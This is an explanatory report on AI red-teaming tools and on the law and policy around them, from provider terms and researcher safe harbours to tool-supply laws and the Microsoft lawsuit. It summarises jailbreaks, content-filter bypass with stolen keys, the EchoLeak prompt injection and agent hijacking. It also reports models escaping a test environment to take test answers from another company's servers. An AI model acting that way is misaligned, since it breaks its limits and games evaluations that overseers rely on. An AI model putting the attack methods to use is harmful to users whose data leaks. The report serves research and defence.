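### Testing a model on someone else's servers

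Running these tools on a commercial model may break the provider's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that usage policies generally prohibit inputs that draw out undesirable answers, and that a provider can respond by closing the account or taking legal action. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, requires customers to get approval before any such test because most of those companies' terms do not support it (*Red Teaming*). Customers who test without approval risk losing access to a model, a provider or the whole platform.

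Automated tests are also easy to notice. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company's systems scan use of its Gemini models for hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, and a tool like garak may send thousands of requests for such content in one run. A tester who works openly is therefore more likely to attract attention than an attacker who sends a few careful messages.

The provider's reaction can also spoil the measurements. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for Cohere's models because the company's system rejected their test inputs as too toxic. A rejection might mean that the safeguards work, but it doesn't show how the model would have answered a less obvious attack. Testers should report whether they counted rejections as passes, which measures the filter and the model together, or left them out, which measures only the prompts that got through.

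Testers can avoid these problems by running a downloaded model on their own computers, but then they learn nothing about the filters around a commercial product. To test those filters, they need the provider's permission or must risk losing their accounts.

### Whether public tools arm attackers

The makers' own descriptions of these tools provide an argument against releasing them. Lopez Munoz and colleagues write that PyRIT lowers the barrier to entry for attacks on machine-learning systems, and Derczynski and colleagues want non-experts to be able to test models quickly. They have security staff in mind, but the tools make attacks easier for everyone. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the people who gain most are those who could not have developed the attacks themselves. Microsoft's red team similarly concedes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that a more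 powerful tool can do more good and more damage.

Derczynski and colleagues accept that garak may at first help malicious users. They answer this concern by pointing to penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. Many testers use Metasploit, a free collection of working attacks on known software flaws that has been public since 2003. Derczynski and colleagues argue that releasing such attacks has prompted research into defences, and that systems tend to become safer when people find and report weaknesses.

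The comparison is partly persuasive. A security team cannot tell whether a defence stops an attack without trying the attack, and most teams cannot write dozens of attacks themselves. But jailbreaks are harder to fix than the old flaws people find with Metasploit, which usually have a patch. Someone who finds a jailbreak with garak can often only add a filter, limit what the application can do or choose another model. The works that Derczynski and colleagues cite are about vulnerability disclosure in general, so they do not show that public tools have made language models safer.

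A better argument for release is that most of what these tools do is more useful to defenders than to attackers. An attacker needs only one harmful answer and can often get it with a jailbreak copied from the internet. Success rates, complete logs and tests of every known weakness are useful mainly to people who have to protect a system. The prompts in a public tool are also the ones that developers can most easily train their models to resist. Derczynski and colleagues admit that a well-protected model may detect some or all of garak's prepared prompts.

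This argument is weaker for the parts of the tools that write new attacks. Both garak and PyRIT can generate inputs that no developer has seen, and an attacker can run the tools against a downloaded model indefinitely without anyone noticing. Some of the resulting attacks may also work on commercial models. If a toolmaker withheld anything, these parts would make the most sense to withhold, but defenders would lose the more realistic test.

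Publishing the prepared prompts also has a drawback for defenders. As developers fix the failures that a static set of prompts reveals, scores go up, but the set becomes less like current attacks. Derczynski and colleagues call this "dataset rot". Passing an old set of probes shows that a model resists old attacks, which is worth checking after every update, but it gives little evidence of how the model handles new ones.

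### The Open Secure AI Alliance and SAFE

In the summer of 2026, both tools became part of a larger effort to share security software. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and taken test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Six days later, Nvidia and about two dozen other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

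Nvidia listed garak and PyRIT among the members' contributions in *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Both had been open source for over two years, so the announcement gave nobody new access to them. Microsoft also contributed RAMPART, which turns findings from red teaming and real incidents into tests that run whenever programmers change their software.

On the same day, the alliance proposed a system for reporting incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Staff from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. SAFE would collect confidential reports about AI agents, which are models that can act on computer systems, and look for recurring failures. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to the system through which pilots and others report aviation safety problems to NASA.

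Members would have to report when an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts and records of the agent's actions. Under the draft, as described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a company would have to report an incident even if it believed its agent was in a simulation.

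The draft sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day deadline is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, which leaves members considerable room to delay. But the deadline does not depend on a complete fix, which suits AI systems. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects the reports of near misses to be the most valuable, since companies never publish them now.

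SAFE would help only some of the people who find jailbreaks and prompt injections. If hidden instructions in an email made an agent leak confidential files, the leak would be a reportable incident. Getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice is not on the draft's list of reportable incidents, even though the draft invites independent researchers to take part. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish reusable tests "where appropriate". Tests based on real incidents would be useful in tools like garak, but they could spread attacks that had been confidential. The working group will need a rule for when to release them.

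It is uncertain how much companies will share. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that a questioner at a conference in Prague suggested members might not want to help their rivals. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that the alliance's success depended on its participants and that hundreds more companies were waiting to join. A long membership list is weak evidence that members are willing to report embarrassing incidents. The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic is a more serious problem, because their models caused the incidents that prompted the proposal.

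The drafters want SAFE to be neutral, with no single company controlling its findings. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, took over the alliance in September, which should help. However, Nvidia is expected to buy Hugging Face, so two of the five companies that led the drafting may soon be one company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). On 1 December Nvidia released another product of the alliance, Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for measuring a model's risks and the effects of attempts to reduce them.

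SAFE also lacks the protection from penalties that gives pilots a strong reason to report their mistakes to NASA. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Axios found no formal safe harbour in the SAFE draft, which would promise companies that they won't face legal consequences for what they disclose. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. That may be true of security staff, but a company's lawyers will probably be more cautious about handing over a detailed record of how its agent broke into someone else's computers.

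## Legal protection for researchers: the 2024 safe harbour proposal

Researchers, like companies, worry about the consequences of a frank report, because telling a developer about a jailbreak usually means admitting to breaking the developer's terms of service. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 22 co-authors proposed a safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated good-faith rules.

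### What a tester risks

Breach of contract is the clearest risk. Every account holder accepts terms of service that include usage policies, which restrict testing with tools like garak. These policies plainly apply to prompting, because they govern what users may ask for. A company could sue over a breach, but closing the account is quicker, and Longpre and colleagues found that the terms often let it do so without an explanation or an appeal.

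Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but one case is public. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees. Its terms also warned people who knowingly infringe intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Many researchers need their accounts for other work, so the account matters more to them than the money.

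The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Companies can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. It is doubtful whether a jailbreak breaks this law, since the user typically has a valid account and sends text in the ordinary way. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act by searching a licence-plate database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. That reasoning favours testers who use their own accounts. However, the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. Testers are probably in a weaker position if they return under another name after a ban, or if their prompt injection makes an assistant hand over another customer's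 files.

The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Its definition covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. A chatbot's racist answer may not count as a security flaw, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing. OpenAI sought dismissal of the New York Times's copyright suit partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT when it prompted the chatbot for evidence.

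Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) is the least obvious of these risks. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Copyright owners can sue, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime. To apply the section to a jailbreak, a court would have to find that a model's safeguards control access to a copyrighted work and that a prompt circumvents them. The US Copyright Office examined both points in 2024 and thought neither was likely.

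### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive the terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was in good faith. Both laws depend on permission, so a developer that authorises research in advance removes most of the basis for a claim, as well as promising not to bring one.

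A developer could keep all of those promises and still close the researcher's account. The technical safe harbour is meant to prevent this. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer an appeal to anyone it suspended, and reinstate accounts it had penalised wrongly. It would also agree not to restrict research merely because the results might be against its interests. Longpre and colleagues argue that without these commitments, bans mainly discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that malicious users are already exploiting.

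In return, researchers would test only the systems that the developer's policy covers and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publication would break the law. They would avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

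Neither promise would protect a researcher from prosecution. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain material, especially images, whatever the purpose, and a company cannot waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments to provide guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbours for this kind of testing. They wrote the proposal with US law in mind and expect that other countries may need different arrangements.

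### Whether malicious users could hide behind it

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because it would depend on what they did, which someone would judge afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose the protection, and companies would still have to prevent misuse. The argument comes from an earlier proposal by Alex Abdo and others to protect research on social media platforms.

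The answer is convincing for the legal safe harbour. A promise not to sue good-faith researchers does not protect someone who uses a jailbreak to write malware, and a person prepared to commit a serious crime is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit over terms of service. The answer is less convincing for the technical safe harbour, because company staff have to decide whether to close a flagged account while the user is still active. If they wait for a review, a malicious user may already have the harmful output.

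Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. Under the first, universities and non-profits would decide who gets access and would be responsible for any misuse by the people they approved. Meta has used a similar arrangement, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary, to give researchers access to social media data. Under the second, researchers would register their topic, timetable and affiliation before they began. The company could suspend unregistered accounts as it does now. Before suspending a registered account, it would check whether the prompts matched the plan and whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

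Both arrangements would make it harder to pose as a researcher, but they would exclude people who work alone, including some who are good at finding jailbreaks. This is in tension with the proposal's criticism that companies' existing access programmes favour people with connections. The proposal also covers every kind of output that a usage policy prohibits. For subjects where one answer could do great harm, such as biological weapons, a developer would have good reason to admit only people it had vetted. Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits outweigh the added risk of misuse, but acknowledge that the question needs more empirical study.

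### What companies promised in March 2024

The proposal includes a comparison of seven companies' policies. None offered a full legal safe harbour for research on harmful outputs.

| Company | Protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave some reason for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Yes | No | Yes |
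| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but allowed adversarial tests if users reported the results | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important defect to correct. Researchers most need protection from a company when they embarrass it, and a promise the company can interpret as it likes gives them little assurance.

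OpenAI added model safety research to its safe harbour in January 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal. This is the clearest sign that the campaign had an effect, although it was unclear how much the new wording covered. Longpre and colleagues wrote to an OpenAI address to ask how its usage policy treated research but received no reply.

The open letter came out on the same day as the paper. Its signatories were experienced researchers, practitioners and advocates from several disciplines, according to a post by eight of the co-authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The letter focused on proprietary models with millions of users, where flaws can cause immediate harm and researchers depend on the company for access.

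The evidence that fear had held research back was thinner. It came from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, who described researchers choosing milder attacks to study, delaying publication or showing sensitive findings only to close contacts. Much of the research also concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers can download it and so have no account to lose. Longpre and colleagues recognise that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start. Those people would be the best evidence of a deterrent, but they are hard to find. This became a problem when the researchers took their case to the government.

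### The request for a DMCA exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, can exempt some uses of copyrighted works from section 1201. Petitioners must show that the section is likely to hinder lawful uses over the next three years. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included several of Longpre's co-authors supported the idea. They asked the Office to widen the exemption to research on "trustworthiness", which would include harmful outputs of all kinds and the jailbreaks that produce them.

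Groups representing copyright owners opposed the request, as did the bodies responsible for copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They objected that the proposed wording could cover almost any computer, including a Blu-ray player with some AI in it. They also argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Office has no power to waive.

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian agreed. Perlmutter considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. She looked only at models that companies run on their own servers, because the petitioners had given no example of section 1201 hindering work on downloadable models. She recommended refusal mainly because section 1201 probably did not apply to what the researchers were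 doing, so an exemption would not help them.

She examined the barriers the researchers had described. A login system controls access, and hacking it might well violate section 1201. But the researchers had described opening new accounts or borrowing a colleague's, and most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without permission. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, do not require the user to supply anything to get in. Slowing requests to stay under a limit is closer to complying with it than to circumventing it.

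Perlmutter then turned to the safeguards themselves. A measure legally controls access if users normally have to apply some information or process, such as a password, to get through. Safeguards do not work this way, because an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts will pass them. She also doubted that a jailbreak counts as circumvention, since the system processes it like any other prompt. The method in the evidence closest to traditional circumvention was that of Zou and colleagues, which adds apparently random text to a request. She thought that even this might not bypass the model's training any more than a cleverly worded question does.

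The evidence of harm did not persuade Perlmutter either. In one study, Baidu had suspended accounts after repeated attempts to jailbreak its chatbot Ernie, which forced the researchers to run a smaller experiment. The same team had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Southen had finished his project on new accounts, and nothing suggested that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under section 1201. Nobody named a researcher who had abandoned a project because of section 1201. Perlmutter also cited Longpre and colleagues' own remark that a legal safe harbour would not prevent account suspensions.

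The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Register on these requests, supported an exemption (NTIA, 2024). It agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but gave more weight to academics' statements that the law deterred them. It also thought that using a jailbreak to get a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer writes for it, could be circumvention. This second point is the stronger one, because a system prompt is text that the developer has tried to keep from users and so resembles a protected work more than a newly generated answer does.

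The researchers lost, but the decision gave them much of what they needed. A researcher sued under section 1201 could cite the Copyright Office's view that jailbreaking probably falls outside it. Perlmutter warned that granting an exemption might wrongly imply that other testing was illegal. But the Office's view does not bind the courts, and she repeatedly said that the evidence before her was thin. Nor does it protect researchers from claims under the CFAA, the terms of service, or the separate rules on making and sharing circumvention tools. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Librarian called section 1201 "ill-suited" to settling policy on new technologies and urged Congress to consider the matter.

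### Protection since 2024

The campaign continued after the refusal, but developers were slow to respond. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for policymakers, that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not research on AI safety. Eight months later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes red teaming of its models. Some bounties do authorise attempts to jailbreak a model, but participants may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

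In January, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which any company can adopt. HackerOne presents it as a shared standard that authorises good-faith testing of AI systems and protects testers from legal action. The company already had a similar statement for conventional security research. The new one also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour that may not be a security flaw, which is where the older safe harbours were weakest. Standard wording also saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for each company. But its value depends on who adopts it, because HackerOne cannot waive another company's terms or authorise tests on that company's models.

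Under the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk must monitor them before and after release and allow external evaluators. The requirement to allow external evaluators proved controversial. It mainly helps evaluators whom a developer has agreed to admit, and many people who find jailbreaks were not invited. Signatories also agree to document their models and to share information with the EU's AI Office and with companies that build on the models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

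The U.S. Copyright Office has begun a new round of DMCA exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives 24 August 2026 as the deadline for new petitions, which the Office has since sorted into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027. Renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030. Anyone seeking an AI exemption, in this round or a later one, will need a concrete example of research that section 1201 prevented. Such an example may be harder to find now that the Office has told researchers the section probably doesn't apply to them.

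## When toolmakers are sued: Microsoft's case over Azure OpenAI

Honest researchers have mostly risked losing their accounts, but in December 2024 Microsoft sued a group of toolmakers. It alleges that they used stolen credentials to run image generators on its servers and sold access to others. One claim concerns getting past content filters, which could matter to anyone who publishes a jailbreak, but most of the case rests on the stolen credentials.

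### What Microsoft alleges

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets approved customers use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, on Microsoft's computers. A customer's software typically identifies itself with an API key, a 52-character code that works like a password. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed prohibited images coming from customers' accounts and traced them to stolen keys. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company's lawyers write that the thieves took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and that Microsoft does not know how they got all of them. Microsoft later said in a feature article that customers had left keys exposed on a public platform.

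The group allegedly wrote software that used these keys to access the models and ran a relay service that hid the activity. Its users made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often for payment; and users. Microsoft alleges that members also gave customers detailed instructions for making illicit content.

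Microsoft filed the suit on 19 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. At first it could not identify any of the ten defendants. In February 2025 it named four: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified a defendant in Illinois but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complications if prosecutors brought criminal charges. It kept the right to bring those claims again.

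### The legal claims

The amended complaint contains seven claims:

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Entering Azure's computers without authorisation |
| DMCA, circumvention | Getting round the key system and the content filters |
| DMCA, trafficking | Supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Making or distributing images whose embedded data name Microsoft as the source |
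| RICO (organised crime) | Running a joint enterprise through fraud |
| Trespass to chattels | Using Microsoft's computers without permission |
| Tortious interference | Using up money in customers' accounts |

Under each of the two DMCA claims, Microsoft can ask for $200 to $2,500 per violation instead of proving its losses. It alleges at least 2,500 violations of each kind, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

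Microsoft treats the stolen access as unlawful regardless of what the defendants did with it. It is suing three users who do not appear to have made any prohibited images. The claims against Yuen come closest to a case about toolmaking alone. Microsoft accuses him of supplying tools and joining the enterprise, but not of entering Azure himself. But it also alleges that he had what appeared to be stolen Google credentials and had adapted the relay software to work with Google's service.

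The claim about content filters is the most relevant to jailbreak research. Microsoft argues that the defendants circumvented its filters as well as its key system, which gave them access to parts of its copyrighted software that it would otherwise have denied them. The argument about keys fits section 1201 of the DMCA well, because a key is information that a user must supply to gain access. The argument about filters is weaker, because the US Copyright Office had concluded two months before the suit that safeguards probably do not control access in the sense that section 1201 requires.

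In December 2025, a federal court applied the same test strictly to the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had ignored robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The court rejected the section 1201 claim because the file is only a request, and a crawler can reach the pages without supplying anything (Sookman, 2025). A filter is a stronger barrier because it blocks some images. But a user who gets past it receives a new image, not a copy of Microsoft's software, so it is hard to see which protected work the user has reached.

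### What the court has done

The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada wrote for Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit that the seizure would help the unit find out who ran the operation and how they made money. Members of the group soon blamed one another. Some sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

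Microsoft obtained these early orders before it had identified the defendants, and nobody had argued the other side, so the orders do not settle whether its legal arguments are correct.

Microsoft has also said that it was referring people to the police in the United States and elsewhere. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its cases, with entries up to June 2026, records the seizure of the group's domains but no judgment or arrests. For a different group, which sold phishing kits, the list includes prison sentences that an Egyptian court imposed in February 2026.

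If the defendants stay abroad and never respond, Microsoft will probably ask for a default judgment. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted it one, along with a permanent injunction, in an earlier suit against two unidentified defendants. In a default judgment, the court accepts the plaintiff's account of the facts and hears no opposing argument on the law. The theft of the keys would also justify most of what Microsoft wants, so the court may never have to examine the claim about filters. No court appears to have decided whether someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account violates the CFAA or section 1201.

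### How this differs from publishing a testing tool

The clearest difference between the conduct alleged in Microsoft's case and ordinary testing is stolen access. People who use garak or PyRIT on a commercial model have to supply their own credentials. They may break the provider's terms, but they have not used another customer's account or spent that customer's money. A toolmaker who included stolen keys, or a way to collect them, would lose this defence.

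Charging money matters less, because companies legitimately sell attack software to security teams. Cobalt Strike, for example, is a commercial program for imitating attacks, and criminals use unlicensed copies of it to spread malware. In April 2023 Microsoft and the program's owner, Fortra, went to court to disrupt the servers hosting those copies. Storm-2139's alleged sales are damaging because the sellers had no right to the service they were selling.

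The seller's knowledge also matters. Anyone who releases a popular attack tool can guess that somebody will misuse it, but helping a particular customer make abusive images is different. The maintainers of an open-source tool could come closer to that kind of help if they kept answering questions from a user who had described a criminal plan.

Publishing the code openly does not protect a toolmaker. Some of Storm-2139's software was on GitHub, which also hosts garak.

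### Laws against making or supplying hacking tools

Some countries make it a crime to supply tools for computer crime, even if the supplier never breaks into anything. In the United Kingdom, this offence is in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added through *Part 5 Miscellaneous* of a 2006 Act. It covers any "article", including a program or data, that could help someone commit offences such as gaining unauthorised access to a computer or impairing its operation. Making or supplying an article is a crime if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. Supplying one is also a crime if the person believes it is likely to be used that way, even if they don't intend it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, according to the current text of *Computer misuse offences*.

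The rule about belief is the greater worry for developers of dual-use tools. The Act does not define "likely", but under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, prosecutors in England and Wales should consider what the program does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. For example, the supplier may have sent it only to vetted security professionals or posted it openly. Prosecutors should also ask whether the program's sole purpose is crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. Suspecting that someone might misuse the program is not enough for a conviction.

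Under this guidance, an established tool is legally safer to publish than a new one. garak's open release counts against it, but it has a well-known owner and many legitimate users. A student who posts a new attack program has no such record, although prosecutors would still have to prove what the student believed.

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, which covers programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data, alarmed the security industry when it came into force in 2007. That September, according to Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), a computer magazine filed a criminal complaint against the government's IT security office for promoting a password cracker.

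Germany's constitutional court eased many of these fears in *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). The central passage, reproduced in the Chaos Computer Club's *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB*, limits the offence to programs developed or modified with the intention of committing these crimes. That intention must also be objectively evident, and a program's mere suitability for crime is not enough. The court found that most of the tools in the case fell outside § 202c, and that the complainants lacked the necessary intent in any event. This protects developers of dual-use tools better than the British rule does, since a German developer does not commit the offence merely by expecting some misuse.

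Article 7 of EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish people who intentionally make or distribute certain tools without right, intending them to be used for attacks on information systems. It covers programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, as well as passwords and access codes. According to the directive's preamble, the requirement of direct intent is meant to protect people who produce tools for legitimate security tests. The article would apply far more easily to someone who traded in stolen API keys for criminal use than to a researcher who published a set of test prompts.

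All three laws also require another computer crime that someone could use the tool to commit. A prompt injection tool that makes a stranger's email assistant hand over private messages could well meet this condition. It is less clear that a jailbreak does if it only lets users obtain forbidden text through their own accounts. In the British case of Allison, the House of Lords held that an employee commits the access offence only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority to access a program or data. A model provider could argue that its terms define such limits, but those terms mostly restrict what customers may ask for, not which data they may access. No court appears to have applied any of the three laws to jailbreak research.

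### What a disclaimer does

Authors often attach a line such as "for educational purposes only" to attack code. The line does not make an unlawful release lawful. At most, it is evidence of the author's intent, and a court would weigh it against everything else the author did.

A disclaimer helps most when the prosecution must prove a criminal purpose and the author's conduct fits the disclaimer. For example, it would support an author whose manual explains how to test one's own chatbot and record the results. It would do little for a seller who gave customers instructions for making illegal images, and might look like an attempt at concealment.

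A disclaimer is weaker evidence of what an author believed, which is the test for supplying a tool under the second British offence. An author can want only students to use a program and still believe that criminals probably will. A detailed warning about criminal misuse might help prosecutors show that the author had thought about it, though recognising a possibility is not the same as believing it likely. A disclaimer also cannot change what a program was built to do, which is central to both the German offence and the DMCA trafficking claim.

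Emails warning a developer before publication are better evidence of an author's good faith than a sentence anyone can paste into a file. Records showing that the author tested only with authorised accounts would also help.

The liability waivers in licences like garak's and PyRIT's affect only claims by users. If a company accepts the licence for a free testing tool, and the tool crashes its chatbot or misses a serious weakness, the waiver may defeat the company's claim for the loss. But English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and German law does not let anyone exclude liability for intentional harm in advance. garak's licence allows for such legal limits and mentions deliberate and grossly negligent acts.

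The waiver does not bind prosecutors or people who never accepted the licence, such as a woman whose face a user puts in an abusive image, or a company whose model the user attacks. The woman or the company would still need a valid claim against the toolmaker, which could be hard to establish when the user's own crime was the immediate cause of the harm. No court appears to have decided such a claim against the maker of a public jailbreak tool.

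## A prompt injection reported as a software flaw: EchoLeak

Researchers who find a prompt injection in a commercial product can often report it like any other software flaw. If the company offers a safe harbour, that protection usually covers this kind of research. The best-known example of a prompt injection reported this way is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Text hidden in an email could make Copilot leak data the recipient could access, without the recipient clicking on anything.

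### From report to publication

Aim Security, an AI security start-up, spent about three months studying how Copilot worked. It found the flaw in January 2025 and told the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports for all Microsoft products. Goldman's (2025) *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Microsoft finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the repair took five months, which he considered very long. He said Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about the flaw because it was new to the company.

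Aim withheld the details until Microsoft had fixed the flaw (SiliconANGLE, 2025), then published them on 11 June 2025. Aim described the attack and named the general weakness "LLM scope violation", in which an attacker gets a model to expose data beyond what it should handle. Gruss hoped that other vendors with similar flaws would "wake up".

Microsoft published a CVE record on the same day, under CVE-2025-32711, a number it had reserved in April. The record describes the flaw in one sentence, so anyone who wanted to understand it had to read Aim's account.

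The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains two severity scores on the usual ten-point scale. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both said the attack was simple, needed no account or click, and exposed confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. Microsoft had the most reason to play the flaw down, so its higher score is reassuring. It said the flaw had not affected any customers, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded no known attacks.

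Under a strict 90-day deadline, Aim would have published by 1 May at the latest, while Copilot was still vulnerable. Waiting was reasonable because Microsoft was working on a fix and there was no sign that attackers had found the flaw. But the makers of other AI assistants got no public warning during those months, and Gruss thought similar attacks might work on their products. Aim was offering temporary protection to its clients who used other agents, so it also had a commercial interest in the publicity.

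### A faster fix for ChatGPT Agent

A repair can be much quicker. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws the testers found that could let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

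CAISI first thought that the product's other defences made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about 50% of the time. CAISI reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI described the work publicly that September.

CAISI had advantages that Aim lacked. OpenAI had invited the tests and given the CAISI team early access, so OpenAI's staff expected reports. CAISI's attack also depended partly on conventional software flaws, which engineers know how to repair. But outsiders can also get a quick response. Kevin Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that the security company Zenity told OpenAI about another agent flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had fixed the flaw by 8 June.

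### Why companies accept these reports

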